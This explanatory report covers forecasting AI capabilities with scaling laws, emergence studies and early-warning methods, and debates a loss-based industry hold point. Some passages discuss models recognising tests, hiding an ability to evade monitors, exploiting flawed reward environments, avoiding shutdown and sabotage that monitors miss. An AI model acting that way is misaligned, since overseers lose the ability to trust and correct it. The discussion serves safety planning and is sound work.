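N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the *irreducible loss*, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the law also relates loss to compute.

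The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Suppose that for some task the second curve is

score = 1/(1 + e^(20(L − 2)))

The table applies both stages to models with 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann's team found best.

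| Parameters | Training operations | Loss | Loss above E | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.68 | 0.99 | 0.0001% |
| 7 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 70 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 700 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 | 98% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above E, with no sign of a threshold in that column. Yet the score rises sharply between the second model and the third. A forecaster with only the first two models would have very little data for fitting the second curve. Small errors in the predicted loss also become larger errors in the predicted score. If the predicted loss of the 70-billion-parameter model is wrong by 0.03 in either direction, its predicted score could be anything from 66 to 87 per cent.

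Hoffmann's team tested their scaling law on a model larger than any they had used to fit it. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. The law implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. The team trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

An influential scaling law from 2020 implied that developers should spend most of their extra compute on larger models instead of more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 team extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased the result towards large models trained briefly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite work that traces the disagreement with later results to other choices, such as how researchers counted parameters and tuned the smaller models. Either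 way, developers trusted the extrapolation, so most large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts, one of them of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction, which it made shortly after the run started and without looking at partial results, was highly accurate.

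OpenAI also predicted a task score, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The task was HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the score was the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. The company sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate with

−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI registered forecasts of the model's performance on coding problems, grouped by difficulty, before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

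OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not estimate pass rates for problems that some models in the fit never solved in a large number of attempts. It therefore forecast GPT-4's improvement only on problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. One trend also reversed without warning. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better.

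### Deriving a scaling law from the statistics of text

Researchers find the exponents of a scaling law by fitting curves to finished training runs, whereas a physicist can calculate k for a lattice that nobody has built. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict these exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text.

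Their own theory applies when the amount of text limits the model. It has no adjustable constants and uses two properties that researchers can measure in the text itself: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer.

A rough argument shows how two statistical properties of text could determine the exponent with which loss falls as training data grows. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−p). In a text of D tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√D, so a model can learn to use context only up to the distance where the correlation equals the noise, about n = D^(1/(2p)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−q) when the model uses n tokens of context, the loss above its minimum falls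 as D^(−q/(2p)). With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the exponent is 0.25.

The theory closely matched the measured curves of small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets. It is a step from a fitted law towards a model of the mechanism, but it explains why loss falls, not how particular abilities arise.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

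In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. According to the summary of their argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), sudden jumps in ability typically appear when researchers use an all-or-nothing metric, such as whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. The same models should improve smoothly on a continuous metric, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

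Suppose a correct answer is 50 tokens long and the model gets each token right independently. If its accuracy per token is 0.90, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 0.99, the chance is about 60 per cent. In the table below, the error per token halves from each row to the next.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected right answers out of 200 | −ln(chance) |
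|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.003 | 11.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 1 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 15 | 2.6 |
| 0.975 | 28% | 56 | 1.3 |
| 0.9875 | 53% | 107 | 0.6 |

The last column roughly halves at every step, so a forecaster can extrapolate it, as Fermi's team did with R²/A. OpenAI fitted the logarithm of the pass rate for the same reason. A test with 200 questions would hide this trend, because the first two models would look equally incapable and the ability would seem to appear with the third. Extrapolating still requires a few observed successes, and at a success rate of 0.80 per token, a tester would need about 70,000 attempts to expect one.

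A model's accuracy can improve smoothly with scale and still have to pass a threshold before the model is useful. If a program crashes whenever one of its 50 steps is wrong, a model that gets 45 of them right doesn't help its user. A criminal whose attack fails at the first mistake has the same problem. The threshold depends partly on the user's circumstances. If a model gets each token of a 50-token answer right 90 per cent of the time, a user who can recognise a right answer and make 100 attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one. At 80 per cent per token, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

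*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's danger by dividing how well people perform a harmful task with its help by how well they perform it without. The ratio is infinite if people cannot do the task at all without help, and the paper treats this as a warning that the system has crossed a qualitative boundary. It suggests forecasting the ratio for new models with a regression on ordinary test scores, but does not try this.

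The choice of metric cannot explain every jump. Snell and colleagues still found jumps on two standard tests when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research suggesting that performance on some tasks stays at chance until pretraining loss falls to a certain level. Some changes inside models are also abrupt. Kendiukhov cites a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer went through a sudden transition early in training and became much better at using the earlier part of a text.

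### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later found that continuous metrics do not always make performance predictable. They tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. For the probability of the correct answer relative to the other listed choices, the figure fell to 40 per cent. Accuracy was even less predictable. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric based on squared errors in the probabilities, did not improve predictability.

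Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.10 and one wrong choice 0.05, with the rest spread over words that are not among the choices. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Its loss is lower because it doubled the probability of the correct answer, but it now picks the wrong one. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probability of each wrong choice changes with scale.

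### Predicting scores directly from compute

Researchers at Apple tried skipping the loss stage. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy on a test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero. With four equally likely choices, for example, a raw score of 62.5 per cent becomes 50. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

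Across twelve tests, the error averaged 4.7 per cent of the true score, ranging from 0.6 per cent on a set of science questions to 13 per cent on a set of programming problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 2.0 per cent, while two versions of the two-stage method had average errors of 6.4 and 6.7 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first stage growing in the second, as in the example above, where an error of 0.03 in loss led to an error of about 10 percentage points in the score.

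The formula has no mechanism behind it, and its constants depend on the training data. Models trained only on general web text scored at chance in coding and maths. Predictions were also unreliable below a certain amount of compute that varied by task. The researchers excluded runs that scored less than five percentage points above guessing, so this method also cannot forecast abilities that the small models lack. It covers only pretraining, although developers now do a great deal of further training before releasing a model.

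### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict an ability while every available model still scores at chance. They used *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning examples raise that loss further. This resembles heating a small sample of powder to stand in for a large one.

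The team took saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from different stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. For each number, they estimated the loss at which scores began to rise above chance. They fitted a curve to these losses and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a larger model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

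On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the most advanced small models to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Test | Compute at emergence, compared with the best model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
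| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The tolerance of 0.1 is generous. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 7 billion parameters needs four to five times more compute to lower its loss by 0.1, so a forecast could be off by the equivalent of about the longest lead in compute and still count as successful. Many of the errors were much smaller.

Snell and colleagues also predicted when models would begin to solve APPS, a harder set of programming problems on which Meta's three LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero. Their estimate was that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a model of that size on the same data. The team does not know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability appears, and suspects the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many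 skills. A developer who fine-tunes a small model and sees no ability could therefore be wrong to conclude that a larger model will lack it too.

### Watching for a circuit before it forms

Forecasters can predict an ability better when they know how it develops inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied the *induction head*, a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". It depends on the *previous-token head*, which forms first and attends to the token just before the current one.

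Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings apart from the random starting point, and recorded when each model's previous-token head passed a set strength and when the model became good at copying repeated patterns. The head's timing predicted the copying ability's timing with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead of 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the run. The best possible alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a lead of only 50 steps.

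He then fixed the rule and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language. When he changed the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the parameters) or the number of examples per step, the alarm no longer came a fixed 975 steps before the ability. Across 80 runs, it came after a fairly constant fraction, about 84 per cent, of the steps the model took to gain the ability. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore suggest that the ability will appear at about step 5,950. This proportional rule passed a separate test in 5 of 5 runs at a new learning rate.

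Howe also tested for false alarms, which studies of early warnings often neglect. He built models that could never form the circuit, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm. But in a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, all 10 models that could not form the induction head set it off. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour. In related experiments, a general statistical indicator that needed no knowledge of the circuit at first seemed to warn very far in advance, but it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training, and it failed a planned retest.

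The experiments cover one ability in very small models. Researchers know the precursor of the induction head because they have reverse-engineered the circuit, but they don't know the precursors of most dangerous abilities. A leading developer also cannot train 30 copies of its largest model to calibrate an alarm. It could still train small models in which the ability cannot form, and Howe considers a library of such models the most useful next step.

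### Forecasting rare behaviour among many more users

A developer also scales up a finished model by releasing it, because the model then receives billions of queries instead of the few thousand used in testing. By the rule of three, 900 queries without a harmful answer rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 0.3 per cent, so 90,000 queries could still produce about 300 harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by calculating the probability that a query will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model refuses almost every time.

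Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 10 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halved when the number of queries rose a hundredfold, so it should halve again at 100,000 queries, giving a highest probability of about 10⁻², or 1 per cent. The researchers fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test.

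They tested this method on requests to several Claude models for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The method underestimated that query's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in a real task.

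The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to billions would require a millionfold extrapolation. They also assumed that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. A similar assumption, that the tests represented later conditions, failed at Oppau. People trying to misuse a model have a reason to send different queries from the testers, since they can keep changing them until one works.

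### When small experiments mislead

Predictions from small models can be unreliable when researchers try too few combinations of settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to try to predict the loss of larger models, with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

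Small models perform well with a narrower range of settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model, and about a 73 per cent chance for the larger one.

Extrapolating too far is risky even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several different samples of 128 runs per size. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. When the team compared two language model designs, one performed better at every size they tested. The extrapolated curves showed the other eventually overtaking it, but only if the team let the two designs have different irreducible losses.

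*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts poorly for runs larger than those it was fitted to, and that its errors increase with the gap in compute. Some developers have made better predictions. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) mentions an accurate one for a 67-billion-parameter model, based on models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But it also cites several studies in which scaling laws held only as long as the mix of training data stayed the same. It argues that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a result will hold at scale, so somebody has to train a larger model and check.

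Using small models to choose training data for a larger one is especially risky. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare how the same candidate datasets ranked when used to train small and large models. With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, low enough that a developer could choose the wrong dataset. Training the small models with very low learning rates made their rankings much more reliable.

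Loss is a good guide to ability only while the data stays fixed. A developer who changes the data could reach exactly the predicted loss and get a model with different abilities from those forecast. Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale.

### How forecasts from trends turned out

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a company will use or what data it will train on, so they usually make predictions by extending past trends over time. In 2026, two forecasters reviewed their own predictions, and both had mostly underestimated progress.

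In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task AI agents would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls this length the *time horizon* and measures it by the time a human expert would need. The best model in January succeeded about half the time on tasks of about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40, to allow for a possible acceleration. A model released in February already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

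Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made formal forecasts from August 2025 and scored them in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes these results.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
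| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026, on track for 6 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd had not expected AI to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath until 2030, and most other forecasters were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open maths problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

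Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he had also given too little weight to further acceleration. Second, he treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent predicts a later rise from 10 to 20, not to 12. Someone could make the same mistake with the table of 50-token answers. If they saw scores of 0.5 and 7.7 per cent and expected another seven points, they would forecast about 15, but the next score is 28.

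The errors went in both directions. Todd's revenue forecast may prove too high, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Two people's reviews are also a small sample. For safety, though, underestimates are the dangerous errors, because a developer who relies on one will reach a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready.

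According to Cotra's review, testers were also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. The estimate of 12 hours had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained only 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks to keep measuring the time horizon until December, so the revised forecast of more than 100 hours might be impossible to score.

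## Using training loss to decide when AI developers should stop and wait

Pretraining loss remains a useful measure for longer than a set of test tasks, because models can keep getting better at predicting text until they reach the irreducible loss. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to set a hold point for the whole industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and called for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

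### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, so GPT-4o typically gave that token a probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40 per cent. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also expects that in this range current ways of auditing models will work less well and models will be more aware of when they are being tested.

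Pachocki argues for using loss because AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to compress data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an ideal compressor needs −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p. Reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.69 nats per token would cut storage from about 1.3 bits per token to 1.0.

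A limit on loss also covers improvements that a limit on training compute would miss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped these models, some of which were the most capable of their time. A limit on loss takes better training methods into account because they lower the loss whether or not they use more compute.

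Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, though, because each splits text into tokens differently. If one company's model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss on the passage is 90. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 130 tokens has a loss of 90/130, or 0.69 per token, which is already inside Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would mostly fix the problem, if everyone used the same test text.

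### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines for METR, which show the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss increasing from 0.022 to 0.156. This is a ratio of 7.1, but the ratio depends on the fit. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

Ordinary scaling laws would have led forecasters to expect the loss to fall more slowly over time. Under the Chinchilla law, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can still remove, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. *Effective compute* counts better training methods as if they were extra operations. If it had been doubling every year, it would have to grow about 137-fold a year (2 to the power of 7.1) for the loss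 to fall 7.1 times faster, and somewhat more because the curve flattens.

The difference affects when a limit would take effect. If the steep fall began at a loss of about 0.90, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around the middle of 2027, instead of in 2035 at the old rate. With METR's range of four to ten, the date could fall anywhere from early 2027 to the middle of 2028.

How long the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. One possible cause is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast is not evidence about what happened in February 2026.

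gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI also had unused compute for larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. That is long enough for a training run of the largest size, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

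The earlier record fits this explanation, because a long period of little change in loss makes any later fall look steep. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how enthusiasm for larger pretraining runs faded around the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which many people found disappointing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

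The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for that. But that change came in 2024, so it could hide some early progress but would not explain a break in 2026.

Anthropic's record, published in December, gives some support to the idea of a backlog. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. AI-assisted research alone would not obviously explain why the break is so much sharper at OpenAI, though it could still be part of the explanation at both companies. The next few models should help settle the matter, since a backlog eventually runs out. Raschka (2026),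 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of the same losses against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### Ability that pretraining loss misses

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in a reply to Pachocki. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss, because developers measure it before the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains in that stage. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

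oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply. The scores come from Anthropic's own index of general ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

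Training loss and scores for general ability have also begun to improve faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general ability began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves. Techkoll points out that they published this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual research.

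A large fall in training loss is still a reason to expect a more capable model, but a steady loss doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026, for example, has a much lower loss than the company's earlier models and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains the model, without making the model any weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. A flawed training task can reward a model for exploiting the flaw. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence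 that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan proposes tracking three more quantities alongside loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a hold point is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors might hide that ability from testers, whereas it has little opportunity to influence its own pretraining loss. Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others.

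### Gaming a limit and storing up progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of Pachocki's proposal in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a developer could easily cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite.

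An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a milder trick could still raise the measured loss enough to mislead them. If a model gives a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up 1 per cent of the test, each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, and the average rises by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of 0.90, even though it predicts the other 99 per cent of tokens as well as before.

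Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Other cases would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also raise the next-token loss. In reply to a similar criticism, Davidmanheim says that loss is probably harder to game than most alternatives, unless the developer is deliberately sabotaging it.

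Even an honest company would keep discovering better training methods while it waited, and it could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. If methods kept improving at the 2026 rate during a six-month wait, the next model's loss could drop by about 0.08, as much as three and a half years of progress at the old rate. A hold point in AI can therefore make the next step larger, which does not happen when the builders of a uranium and graphite pile stop to take measurements. Developers would also need a rule for the size of that step. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, and a competitor that had not agreed to the limit could use them immediately.

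Larsen and colleagues still conclude that the proposal would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki does not mention. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on loss alone might not hold progress back for long. One alternative is to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of such activities in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* and say it has to work even if companies relabel their activities to avoid it.

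### Calibrating a limit to a particular danger

A reactor physicist can explain why k = 1 is the threshold, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a loss of 0.70. Pachocki extrapolated the range from recent progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve.

To connect the loss limit to a danger such as help with making a biological weapon, developers would need a second curve that converts loss into performance on that task. They would have to test each model after the best available reinforcement learning, since people would use it in that form. They would also have to measure loss on text about the relevant subject, since a company could remove most of the biology from its training data and still reach the same loss on code.

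Reinforcement learning would require a safety margin, and we can estimate its size very roughly from published figures. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is a reasoning model. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. If each point corresponds to the same drop in loss as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o3's gain was equivalent to a drop of about 0.06, or nearly five months of progress at the 2026 rate. If a dangerous ability appeared at a loss of 0.70 in models with little reinforcement learning, the limit would have to be about 0.76 or higher to allow for training like o3's. Three models are far too few to rely on, and developers have improved reinforcement learning since o3, so the margin should probably be wider.

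Fine-tuning could supply some of the missing evidence before a large model exists. The method that Snell and colleagues used to predict when ordinary abilities emerge could, in principle, estimate the loss at which a dangerous ability would emerge. Developers could then register the forecast and check it against the next model, starting with harmless abilities. A few correct forecasts would give the limit a better basis than the present extrapolation. Larsen and colleagues would not wait for these results, because they think inadequate safety and security are reason enough to slow down now. Their argument supports setting the limit close to the current loss, whatever its value.

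The condition for lifting the limit also needs calibration. A hold point requires a measurement and a pass mark, and "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" describes only a tool. Developers might require a monitor to miss fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at sabotage. To show this by the rule of three, they would have to run about 3,000 staged attempts without a miss. The result would apply only to models that behave the same way when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as loss falls, so the same evidence would become weaker with each new limit.

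## Estimating whether AI progress or AI misbehaviour could feed on itself

A hold point is useful only if developers have time to act on what they measure there. They would have less time if AI systems did AI research, because each improvement could speed up the next. AI systems that misbehave might also pass the tendency on to the systems they help to build. Researchers have a model of each kind of feedback, and both have a threshold like k = 1.

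Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile, and Grace clarified the comparison. In AI, the chain reaction would be one of improvements, known as *recursive self-improvement*. To test the comparison, forecasters need an equivalent of k that they can estimate before any such chain reaction starts.

### The returns parameter

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of hardware. Let C be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose that every time C doubles, S goes through r doublings. That number is the *returns parameter*, and with suitable units

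S = C^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research each month, so C grows at a rate equal to S:

dC/dt = S = C^r

The growth rate of S is then

(dS/dt)/S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates as the software improves. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

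| Doubling of S | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 14.3 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 3rd | 17.0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 5th | 24.0 | 12 | 7.6 |
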